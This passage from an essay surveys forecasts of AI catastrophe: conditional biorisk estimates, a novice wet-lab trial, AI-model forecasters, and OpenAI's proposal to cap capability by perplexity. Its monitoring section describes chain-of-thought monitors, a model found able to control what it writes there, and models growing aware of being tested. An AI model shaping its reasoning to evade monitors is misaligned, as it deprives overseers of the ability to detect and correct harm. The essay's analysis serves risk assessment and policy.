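The generalists gave similar answers. The safeguards in the last row are closed weights, protection against prompts that trick a model into answering, and a law requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. The 0.4 percent should be compared with the 1.25 percent above it, not with the 1.5 percent that people usually quote. Going by the median answers, the safeguards would remove almost nine-tenths of the risk that AI adds.

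Comparing the 0.3 and 1.5 percent forecasts separates how dangerous experts think AI that matches virologists would be from when they expect it. An expert who doubts that AI will match virologists before 2040 and one who expects it next year must both assume that it has already happened, so differences in their answers can't come from their timelines. Each expert also gives both forecasts, so their beliefs about the number of would-be attackers or the state of public health affect both.

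The separation isn't perfect. A world in which AI passes the test early is probably one in which AI has advanced quickly in other ways, and experts may have added some risk for those too. Nor is 0.3 percent the risk without the ability, because it already allows for the chance that AI gets there:

overall risk = p × (risk with the ability) + (1 − p) × (risk without it)

where p is the chance that AI has the ability. Take a forecaster who answers 0.3 and 1.5 percent and thinks p is 10 percent. For that person the risk without the ability is about 0.17 percent, so the ability multiplies the risk by nine and not by five. The same forecaster can't consistently put p above 20 percent, since a 20 percent chance of a 1.5 percent risk already makes 0.3.

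The participants were badly wrong about p. Most thought AI would not match the top virologists until after 2030. The institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio tested OpenAI's o3 in April 2025, within months of the survey, and found that it already did. AI had probably also reached another of the 13 capabilities, giving strong answers to long questions about making biological threats.

A conditional forecast should still hold if experts misjudge when AI will meet the condition, because it doesn't depend on the date. The study can therefore be read as putting today's risk at 1.5 percent a year, provided that passing the test means what the experts assumed. A model can pass early because the test was easier than people expected, or less relevant to making a virus. An expert who pictured an AI that could guide anybody through laboratory work might not stand by the 1.5 percent if the AI that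 passed is instead one that answers troubleshooting questions very well.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how much such models help people doing hands-on laboratory work. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked without guidance in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet with all AI tools blocked. The other 77 could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including o3, without the safety classifiers that might have blocked their questions.

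All participants had four hours of training in using language models before they were randomly assigned to groups. They then received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

The main measure was whether a participant finished three tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence: keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling two rings of DNA called plasmids, and producing adeno-associated virus, which is not known to cause disease. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) finished all three, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

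Other results slightly favoured AI. In the cell task, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the internet group, a difference that just missed the usual standard for statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also split the work into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The models were least useful for assembling DNA, where they often suggested wrong sequences and materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

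So few people finished that Hong and colleagues also ran an unplanned analysis that pooled the results of all the tasks. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be a modest hindrance or more than a doubling. The planned comparison could not have settled this either, because with so few successes it had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

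The trial is good evidence that in mid-2025 a model's score on a virology test greatly overstated what a novice could do with the model, but it is much weaker evidence about later models. Hong and colleagues point out that newer tools built for biology make fewer errors in handling DNA sequences, and that people will get better at using AI for help. They warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case. But in other respects the trial was easier than a real attempt, because the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials and nobody had to join the tasks into one project. The trial also covered only novices, whereas Anthropic's judgement that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced groups is about people who already have skills and money.

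Seventy-seven forecasters tried to predict the results before they were known. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports their median predictions for the share of people who would finish all three tasks.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
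| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists did worst, even though they know the work better than the other groups. The groups are too small to prove that superforecasters are better at this, but the result is a reason not to assume that people who understand a subject can also forecast it.

The same people estimated the chance that a human-caused outbreak, deliberate or accidental, would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage in 2028. Their median was 0.3 percent. That makes it hard to read 1.5 percent as today's risk, because o3 had already matched the virologists by then. The comparison is loose because the two estimates came from different people answering slightly different questions. Of the 65 who answered again after learning the trial's result, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2 percent.

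Parry and colleagues also asked what a future trial would have to find to change the forecasters' minds. If 25 percent of novices finished the tasks with AI and only 5 percent without it, the median risk estimate would rise from 0.3 to 0.7 percent. A fivefold increase in laboratory success would therefore only slightly more than double the estimated risk. That makes sense if most of the danger depends on other things, such as how many people want to cause an epidemic, or comes from accidents in professional laboratories, which don't require a novice.

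A trial result is a better condition for a forecast than a test score because it measures something closer to the harm. The forecasters expected only 7 percent of novices with AI to succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11 percent in 2030. Given how far forecasters have underestimated AI's test scores, someone should repeat the trial.

### Forecasts made by AI models

Expert panels are slow to assemble, and their forecasts go out of date. In September, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced the Automated AI Risk Outlook, which uses AI models as forecasters instead. The institute selects four of the highest-scoring models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score, with no more than one from each model family. The first four were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Fable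 5.1 and Opus 5.

Each model searches the web and submits its probabilities with a short rationale and its main sources. The dashboard gives the median of the four models' probabilities, and the process runs every week (Forecasting Research Institute, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, 2026).

At launch, the forecast probability of an AI-caused catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity was 0.01 percent within 12 months, 0.47 percent by 2030, 6 percent by 2050 and 12.3 percent by 2100. The models' forecasts differed considerably, with Opus 5 at 1.5 percent and Astra at 7.5 percent for 2050.

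To connect risk to capability, the institute has each model forecast the best score on the index six months ahead. The model then forecasts the risk again, assuming a score higher or lower than its forecast. In September, the median forecast for March 2027 was 176. When each model assumed a score it had given a one-in-four chance of being exceeded, its estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. The same increase would raise the median risk estimate from 0.47 to about 0.67 percent.

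Human experts' risk estimates differed much more between scenarios when the Forecasting Research Institute gave them more extreme futures to consider. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel, which began with 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the panel's answers from May and June 2026. If progress is slow, so that by 2030 AI is no more than a capable assistant, the median expert puts the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08 percent. If progress is rapid and AI can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical work, the figure is 1 percent. Between the slow and rapid scenarios, the estimated risk rises from 1 to 5 percent by 2050 and from 2 to 10 percent by 2100.

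The panel's overall figure for 2030 is 0.3 percent. A forecaster would arrive at nearly the same number by giving rapid progress a one-in-four chance and treating everything else as slow:

0.25 × 1% + 0.75 × 0.08% = 0.31%

About four-fifths of this total comes from the rapid case, so the estimate depends heavily on the chance of rapid progress. If that chance were 50 percent, the total would be 0.54 percent. The one-in-four chance used here is invented, but the panel answered a related question. The experts predicted what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario fitted best, and their average answer was 23 percent. An institute report presented this figure as the probability of rapid progress, and the institute reworded the report after readers noticed, according to the forum discussion of *Introducing LEAP*.

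Whether AI models should be trusted as forecasters is disputed. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from 2024, so the AI systems are being compared with a human baseline that has not been updated. The institute acknowledges this limitation and plans to collect new human forecasts. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) also objects that forecasters on part of the benchmark are given the current prediction-market price, and that by August none of the 527 entries had reliably beaten it.

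Even if parity on the benchmark were undisputed, it would give limited support to the catastrophe figures, because the benchmark contains only questions that resolve soon enough to be scored. The models can also find the experts' published estimates online. The fact that 0.47 and 0.3 percent are close is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

### How one survey gets 0.3 percent and another 21.5

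*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts, conducted in late 2025 and led from MIT and the University of Queensland. The survey used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see the others' answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Of 24 kinds of risk, the experts gave the highest estimate to AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception, weapons development and hacking, with a 21.5 percent chance of a catastrophe by 2030. That is about 70 times the other panel's figure for AI as a whole.

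| | The institute's panel | The MIT study |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a catastrophe | More than 10% of people die within five years | More than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm to things like democracy or privacy |
| Who answered | A standing panel from industry, academia and policy | Specialists in harms from AI, each answering only on their own fields |
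| What they answered | The probability of one event | How to divide 100 points among five levels of severity |
| Assumed policy | None | No new measures against AI risks |
| How the answers were combined | Median | Mean |

The definitions probably explain most of the gap. A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, so the panel's threshold for deaths is 800 times the MIT study's, and the panel set no alternative threshold for financial losses. The MIT study's financial threshold is not far above existing losses. Saeri and colleagues first set it at $10 billion, but raised it because some of the risks already did more damage than that every year.

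The institute's panel also answered a question with a low threshold. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that an event driven by AI would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, and a 25 percent chance that it would happen by 2031. (If the 25 percent assumes that the event happens by 2050, which the institute's wording leaves open, the overall chance by 2031 is nearer 16 percent.) So largely the same experts who gave 0.3 percent for one kind of catastrophe came close to the MIT figure for another. The forecasts agree somewhat less than the figures suggest, because 50 deaths is a far lower threshold than a million.

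Selection could push the MIT estimates up further. Saeri and colleagues recruited experts through invitations, referrals and an open self-nomination form, and they acknowledge that respondents may be more worried than experts in general. Respondents rated only the risks they specialise in, so the estimate for dangerous capabilities comes from people who chose to work on them. The institute's panel is more mixed. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the 277 experts who answered one early survey included 60 economists and 57 people from industry, though the largest group was 97 staff of policy think tanks.

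The points system may also have raised the estimates. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is conceivable but very unlikely will want to put some points in the top category, and even 5 points out of 100 is a one-in-twenty chance. All 24 risks, including loss of privacy, came out at 5 percent or more even in a scenario with sensible countermeasures, which hints at this effect. But the experts may have meant these figures literally, since the top category included severe harms to privacy and democracy. In the same scenario, the figure for dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5 to 12 percent.

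A few very high estimates can raise the mean a lot without changing the median. If six forecasters say 0.3 percent, two say 5 percent and two say 50 percent, the median is 0.3 percent and the mean is about 11 percent. Saeri and colleagues found that their experts disagreed most about the chance of the worst outcomes. They report a 95 percent interval of 16.9 to 26.4 percent around the mean of 21.5 percent. This interval describes how much the mean might shift with a different sample of similar experts, so the true risk could lie far outside it.

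The study's 24 probabilities also can't be combined into an overall probability of catastrophe. Eighteen of the risks had at least a 10 percent chance of causing one, and if they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 percent or more. Saeri and colleagues warn against this calculation because the risks overlap and are likely to be correlated. For example, an AI system that helps design a bioweapon would fit under two of the risks.

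Little of this reached the public. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported that experts saw a one-in-five chance that, within five years, AI would acquire dangerous abilities with weapons or do harm on a scale "that could kill millions". It omitted the financial and intangible harms that could also count as a catastrophe, so the number seems to be about mass death. The study's ranking of risks is more useful than its probabilities, because the wording, the format and most of the selection effects apply to all 24 risks.

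### Can such probabilities guide policy?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should ignore numbers like these when the subject is human extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they argue that a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic by pointing to similar past events, as a car insurer does, or to a reliable theory, as astronomers partly can for asteroid impacts. There are no past events similar to extinction by AI, and nobody has a reliable theory of how technology and governance will develop. That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, which might still deserve trust if the forecaster had a good track record.

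They then argue that no track record could be good enough. Suppose one forecaster knows and reports the true probability of every event, and another does the same but never goes below 1 percent. The second overstates every risk below 1 percent, and overstates a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold. To be 95 percent sure of seeing the first score better, an evaluator would have to check around a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and around a trillion under another. The first rule also gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who says zero and is wrong, so an unsure forecaster has reason to give a higher estimate.

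Narayanan and Kapoor add that people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to study it, and that there is little evidence to correct them if they are wrong. In the institute's 2022 tournament on existential risk, participants spent months trying to persuade one another. Afterward, the median AI expert still gave a 3 percent chance of extinction from AI by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent, though Carlsmith's reviewers differed by even more.

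This criticism applies less to the biological study, because epidemics have happened before and a laboratory trial can measure one of the links between AI and a new epidemic. The objection about records still fully applies. If the yearly risk is 0.3 percent, 2028 has a 99.7 percent chance of passing without such an epidemic, and if the risk is 1.5 percent, the chance is 98.5 percent, so a year without one would hardly favour either estimate.

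In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024), a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that putting probabilities on rare and unique events is useful for policy. The essay also presents forecasts as a complement to scenario planning, and as a way to hold people to account by tracking who has been right about AI progress. This defense answers only part of the objection to such probabilities, because a good record on AI progress may not carry over to catastrophes.

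A reader's comment under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay makes what seems to me the stronger reply.

If nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary, or that it would increase the risk, as Narayanan and Kapoor claim. A government that does nothing is also acting on an estimate, namely that the risk is low. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want to limit people's freedom, and recommend policies that would help whether the risk is large or negligible. Much of the disagreement is therefore about who has to prove their case, and better forecasts won't resolve that.

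The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* examines the accuracy of forecasts on the 38 questions from the 2022 tournament, out of 172, that have known answers. Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance of this happening by 2025, and experts 8.6 percent. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent and experts 24.6 percent.

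Over all 38 questions, which included climate technology and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate, and people's accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk. These results are therefore not evidence that the experts' higher estimates of catastrophe are nearer the truth. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple rule that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, which is some support for panels over lone experts, at least on questions about the next few years.

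These results support Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that we can't yet use forecasters' records on ordinary questions to tell whom to believe about catastrophes. They also support asking conditional questions, because capability is the part of a forecast that people can check, and forecasts of it have been too low. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects, and Narayanan co-wrote the paper that introduced the institute's expert panel.

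Some conditional forecasts of harm can also be checked later. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025. The panel's median forecast for 2031 is $46 billion if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. By then, people will know how fast AI advanced and how large the losses were. They can't expect to learn as much about whether a forecast of a 0.3 percent chance of catastrophe was accurate.

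## OpenAI's proposal to set limits by a general measure of capability

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how capable their systems may become. Each threshold in OpenAI's own framework concerns one danger, such as hacking. The new limits would depend partly on a general score for capability, so they could cover dangers that nobody had foreseen.

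In the statement, OpenAI sets out two principles. The first calls for evolving limits on how far superintelligence (AI much more capable than people) exceeds human ability. Altman and Brockman argue that people may be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it is vastly beyond their understanding. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and as people themselves become more capable. The second principle would require developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. A company with excellent safeguards would satisfy the second principle but could still be restricted by the first.

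Altman and Brockman want shared standards because a company that is cautious alone puts itself at a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", and they complain that they make such decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. In a post quoted by NDTV Profit (2026), Altman calls the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details "will matter a lot".

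Most of the technical argument comes from OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, which appeared on 22 November.

### What perplexity measures

A language model works through a text one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Perplexity summarises how much probability the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. For a text of N tokens,

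log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

where p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first token that actually appeared, p₂ the probability for the second, and so on. Lower scores are better. If the model always gives the right token a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, the same as for blind guessing among eight equally likely tokens.

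Lambert shows in *Perplexity of a probability distribution* that the average is geometric. Probabilities of one in two and one in 32 also give a perplexity of 8, because 8 is the square root of 2 × 32. A confident mistake therefore greatly raises a model's perplexity. OpenAI publishes the log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss, so a perplexity of 8 would appear on its graph as 2.08.

Pachocki's case for perplexity as a measure of intelligence starts from the equivalence between prediction and compression. A model that predicts well can also compress well, because a program can store a token in three bits if the model gives it a probability of one in eight, and in fewer bits if the token is likelier. Predicting the next line of a computer program takes some knowledge of the programming language, and predicting the line that fixes a subtle bug takes some understanding of the bug. In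 his simplified account, a developer first pretrains a model to predict a huge body of data, then uses prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to bring out its latent abilities. Perplexity tracks the first stage, and Altman and Brockman call it their "closest approximation of model IQ".

The measure also stays useful for longer than most tests. The benchmarks that researchers used for GPT-2 and GPT-3 had little left to measure by the time of GPT-4, whereas a developer can score old and new models on the same held-out text, which none of them saw in training. Developers can forecast the score, too. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes predicting GPT-4's final loss from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. A company could therefore estimate a model's score before paying to train it, which is useful if the limit applies to development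 as well as release.

### The published trend

OpenAI's figures come from a fixed snapshot of its internal code. The table converts them to perplexities and average probabilities, assuming they use natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Average probability of the right token | Ability that OpenAI links to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
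| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | below 0.8 | below 2.23 | above 45% | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| Model that began solving open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Answers to long-standing questions |
| Expected next window | 0.70 to 0.68 | 2.01 to 1.97 | 50% to 51% | Unknown |

The increase from 37 to 47 percent compounds with each token. Over a passage of 100 tokens, a model with a loss of 0.76 gives the actual text about ten billion times the probability that a model with a loss of 0.99 gives it.

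The mathematics result is Pachocki's main evidence that a small fall in the score can bring a sudden change in ability. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, answers began to come one after another once the company upgraded to the model that scored 0.76. Pachocki thinks something similar could happen in AI research as soon as 2027.

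He also stresses that nobody could predict that these abilities would appear at these scores. He doesn't know what will appear between 0.70 and 0.68, or whether OpenAI is testing for it yet.

In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that the graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Scores improved from GPT-5.3 onwards, with a very large gain by GPT-6.2. OpenAI attributes the steep improvement in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and only partly to automated research.

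Some of the curve's shape may come from the measurement. The philosopher Toby Ord is concerned that the curve is an artefact, and OpenAI admits that it had little held-out data. thezvi doubts that this explains the trend. Even so, the mathematics result is only 0.06 from the start of the next window, so an error of 0.02 or 0.03 could greatly affect where a limit falls.

### Why the first threshold would concern monitoring

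Altman and Brockman write that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. They therefore want the criteria for passing the first threshold to focus on monitorability, meaning how well people can tell what a model is doing and why.

One way to monitor a model is to have another model read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes this as potentially far more effective than monitoring only what a model does and says. It works less well if the model can control what it writes there, as OpenAI found Astra could. Pachocki expects current methods of checking alignment to get even worse, and models to become more aware of when they are being tested or trained. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that he had already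 written in September that no developer had solved these problems well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Researchers also study how well people and weaker models can oversee systems more capable than themselves.

Developers would stop at the first limit until they reached a concrete milestone. *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) quotes Pachocki's example of such a milestone, a successor to the monitors that read chains of thought.

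The threat model behind the proposal is loss of control. If people couldn't monitor a model with a propensity for harm, it could do a lot of harm before anyone noticed.

The link between perplexity and monitorability isn't fixed, however, because monitorability also depends on how a developer builds a model. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, perplexity hardly changed, but developers began building models that reason at length in readable text, which gave monitors much more to examine. A direct test of monitorability is therefore better evidence of danger than a perplexity score. The score only sets in advance the point at which a developer must pass the test.

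A threshold of this kind does less to prevent misuse. The developer of the virus-coaching model might monitor it very well on its own servers, pass the test and then publish the weights, letting people run unmonitored copies. Altman and Brockman want the standards to minimise misuse by third parties but don't explain how. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* raises the question of whether developers of open-weight models would accept any cap.

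### Measuring the distance from people

The first principle concerns how far AI exceeds people, but a perplexity score can't show how far ahead AI is in the ways that affect control, because people are very bad at predicting tokens. *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction* reports that people did consistently worse than even a small model roughly the size and quality of GPT-1, which could do very little that mattered. AI therefore passed people on this measure long before it became dangerous.

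Other general scales compare AI systems with people. *Levels of AGI* (artificial general intelligence), a 2023 paper by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, graded performance and generality separately. An "emerging" system matches or slightly beats an unskilled person, a "competent" one reaches at least the median skilled adult, and the next two levels start at the 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults. A "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. At the time, the paper classed ChatGPT as emerging but general, and the protein-structure program AlphaFold as superhuman but narrow.

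Morris and colleagues treated autonomy separately, with levels running from a tool that a person fully controls to an agent that acts alone. Greater ability makes more autonomy possible, but people still choose how much to allow. This distinction helps in estimating risk because the same model can be much more dangerous as an unsupervised agent than as an adviser. The capability scale is hard to use as a basis for limits because Morris and colleagues did not supply a set of tests for assigning its levels. Its top level also includes everything from slightly better than the best person to incomprehensibly better, the range that Altman and Brockman want to divide up.

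METR's time horizon has no such ceiling in principle. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the horizon at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. METR later corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to a fifth. By May it had added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours.

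Over the whole period since 2019, the horizon doubled about every seven months, but METR's January figures gave a doubling time of only 89 days since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute later estimated 4.2 months, using the length of task that models complete 80 percent of the time. A horizon of 16 hours in March 2026 would grow by the end of November to about 35 hours with a doubling time of seven months, 64 hours with four months and 107 hours with 89 days.

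Nobody can yet say which is right, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Longer tasks are expensive to create, since skilled people have to spend days or weeks doing them. A model with a 16-hour horizon also fails half of the tasks of that length, so it can't necessarily do two days of somebody's job.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates how hard each of its benchmarks is and how able each model is. It can therefore compare models that took different tests, and new benchmarks can replace those that have become too easy. Its units have no meaning outside the index, so it can't show how far a model is from human ability. Its scores are also uncertain. Epoch gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an interval from about 151.5 to 158.4, which spans nearly half a year of progress at the recent rate.

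### When the general measures disagree

If all these scales measured the same thing, it wouldn't matter much which one developers chose. They have disagreed substantially.

| Measure | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (August 2025) | High reading in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-perplexity on OpenAI's code | 0.91 | Little changed | 0.76 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 126 | 150 | 167 (GPT-6 Astra) |
| METR's time horizon | 3.5 minutes | 214 minutes | At least 16 hours (Claude Mythos Preview) |

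The time horizon grew about 60-fold between GPT-4 and GPT-5, while perplexity barely changed. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that growth in the best score on its index became 90 percent faster in April 2024, and that growth in METR's time horizon became 40 percent faster that October, roughly when reasoning models appeared. If developers had agreed in 2023 to stop slightly below GPT-4's perplexity, the limit would have allowed most of this progress.

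In 2026 the difference went the other way. OpenAI's perplexity fell steeply, but the best score on Epoch's index rose at about 16 points a year, close to its earlier rate. (METR's finding that scores were rising 1.9 times as fast concerned Anthropic's models alone.)

Perplexity did not reflect the earlier gains because it measures one prediction at a time, and a model can do more by thinking for longer. If a model solves a hard problem in one attempt out of ten and can recognise a correct answer, 20 independent attempts raise its success rate to 88 percent without changing its perplexity. Mint's *Explained* quotes Pachocki conceding that chain-of-thought reasoning brings "a drastic increase in capabilities" without reducing perplexity.

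Gains from reasoning lasted for most of three years. They may still run out eventually, and he could argue that they must, because reasoning only draws out abilities learned in pretraining. A company held back by a perplexity limit would also have a strong incentive to spend its money on longer reasoning instead, because the limit wouldn't count that progress.

A jump in one dangerous skill is even easier to miss. If one token in 10,000 of the test data is about handling viruses, and a new model's log-perplexity falls from 3 to 1 on those tokens but doesn't change on the rest, the overall score falls from 0.7600 to 0.7598. OpenAI's test data is its own code, so virology probably makes up an even smaller share of it. OpenAI's o3 caught up with the virologists' test scores during the years when perplexity was flat.

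A low perplexity score doesn't even guarantee that a model's best guesses are right, as Google DeepMind researchers cited in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* point out. A model that always gives the right token a 45 percent probability and a wrong one 55 percent ranks the wrong token first every time, yet its log-perplexity is 0.80. Another model gives the right token 99 percent in nine cases out of ten and 0.01 percent in the tenth. It is right in those nine cases but scores worse, at 0.93. Such extreme cases are unlikely in practice, and among models built in similar ways, lower perplexity has generally gone with greater ability.

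OpenAI answers most of these objections by saying it would use perplexity alongside other evaluations. This is sensible, but those other evaluations, which OpenAI hasn't specified, would have to catch the virology case and the gains from reasoning. Perplexity would mainly add protection against abilities that come from better pretraining and that nobody has thought to test for.

### Comparing one developer with another

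A shared limit also requires scores that are comparable across companies, but perplexity depends on how a model divides text into tokens. If a model gives the word "cat" a probability of one in eight as a single token, its perplexity on the word is 8. If it instead predicts the three letters separately, with a probability of one half each, the word still has a probability of one in eight, but the perplexity is 2.

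Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggested measuring bits per byte instead, which fixes this problem. In the example, both methods need three bits for three bytes of text, or one bit per byte. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's data and reported a score of 0.819, which it considers about level with the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. The scores can be compared directly because the two companies' models divide text the same way. Suleyman called Microsoft's access to the data a special case.

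The choice of data is harder to settle. A model trained on a lot of code will do better on OpenAI's test than an equally capable one trained mostly on books. A company could therefore stay within a limit by training on less code. Changing the test data and keeping it secret would make this harder, but someone would have to hold the data and run the tests. Pachocki believes developers will find comparable methods if they make transparency a goal.

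No one knows the lowest score a perfect predictor could reach, either, because some of what programmers write is unpredictable. If that minimum were 0.60, going from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove 38 percent of the remaining avoidable error. If it were 0.30, the same change would remove 13 percent. Pachocki expects smaller improvements in score to bring larger gains in intelligence as models approach the minimum, so equal steps on the scale wouldn't be equal steps in capability. Negotiators would have to choose each new limit without knowing how large an increase in capability they were permitting.

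### What remains undecided

Constantin (2026) observes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the statement of 30 November doesn't specify what the first limit should be, who would check that developers comply with it or what would happen if one didn't. Pachocki's essay also omits a first limit and a date. Altman and Brockman think society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence, but they don't propose how it should do so.

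Most published reactions address the essay, and many praise OpenAI for releasing the data. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural measure to track and build limits around. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, writing in a personal capacity, was unsure perplexity is exactly the right measure but thought it much better than computing power, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from getting more out of the same computers. Perplexity would reflect gains of this kind that a cap on computing power would miss, provided they improve pretraining.

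Nathan Calvin of Encode wants Anthropic to release equivalent figures. thezvi agrees, and would accept for now figures that only let outsiders compare each company's models with its own earlier ones. Those would show how fast a developer is advancing but wouldn't support a common limit. He notes that Anthropic prefers tests of specific capabilities but hasn't named a concrete alternative. He adds that securities law may make it hard for the company to publish before 14 December, when the quiet period after its stock market listing ends.

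Microsoft has committed to sharing its scores, which is a much smaller commitment than agreeing to stop at a given score. When Pachocki's essay came out, The Vanguard USA found no mention of another developer accepting the proposed limits.

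## Models of how fast AI develops and spreads

A proposal like OpenAI's depends on how much time is left, because developers would have to agree on a capability limit before their models passed it. Several research groups model how fast AI is advancing and forecast when it will reach a given ability. These forecasts mostly don't include a probability of harm, but they help estimate risk by showing how long people have to prepare.

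Suppose a dangerous ability is three doublings of METR's time horizon away. It would arrive in 21 months if the horizon doubles every seven months, the long-run average, and in 12 months if it doubles every four, as some recent estimates suggest. At the faster pace, vaccine makers, software companies and regulators would have nine fewer months to prepare.

### From computing power to automation

Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), a report for Open Philanthropy, is a forerunner of today's models. Davidson measured progress by effective compute, the computing power used to train a model multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If researchers can get the same result from half the computing power, effective compute doubles.

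He asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily do 20 percent of mental tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that could do all of them. Suppose, for example, that full automation needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as the 20 percent level, and that effective compute grows tenfold a year. The transition would take four years. But AI that can do a fifth of all mental work can also help improve chips and software. If this help makes effective compute grow tenfold every six months after the first two years, the transition would take three years.

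Davidson's median was also about three years. He gave a one-in-four chance of less than a year and a one-in-ten chance of less than three months. These figures concern what AI could do, and employers might take much longer to hand the work over to it.

### When research speeds itself up

AI that improves its own software could make the transition very short, but this isn't guaranteed, because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. The outcome depends on a ratio:

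r = doublings of software efficiency ÷ doublings of research input

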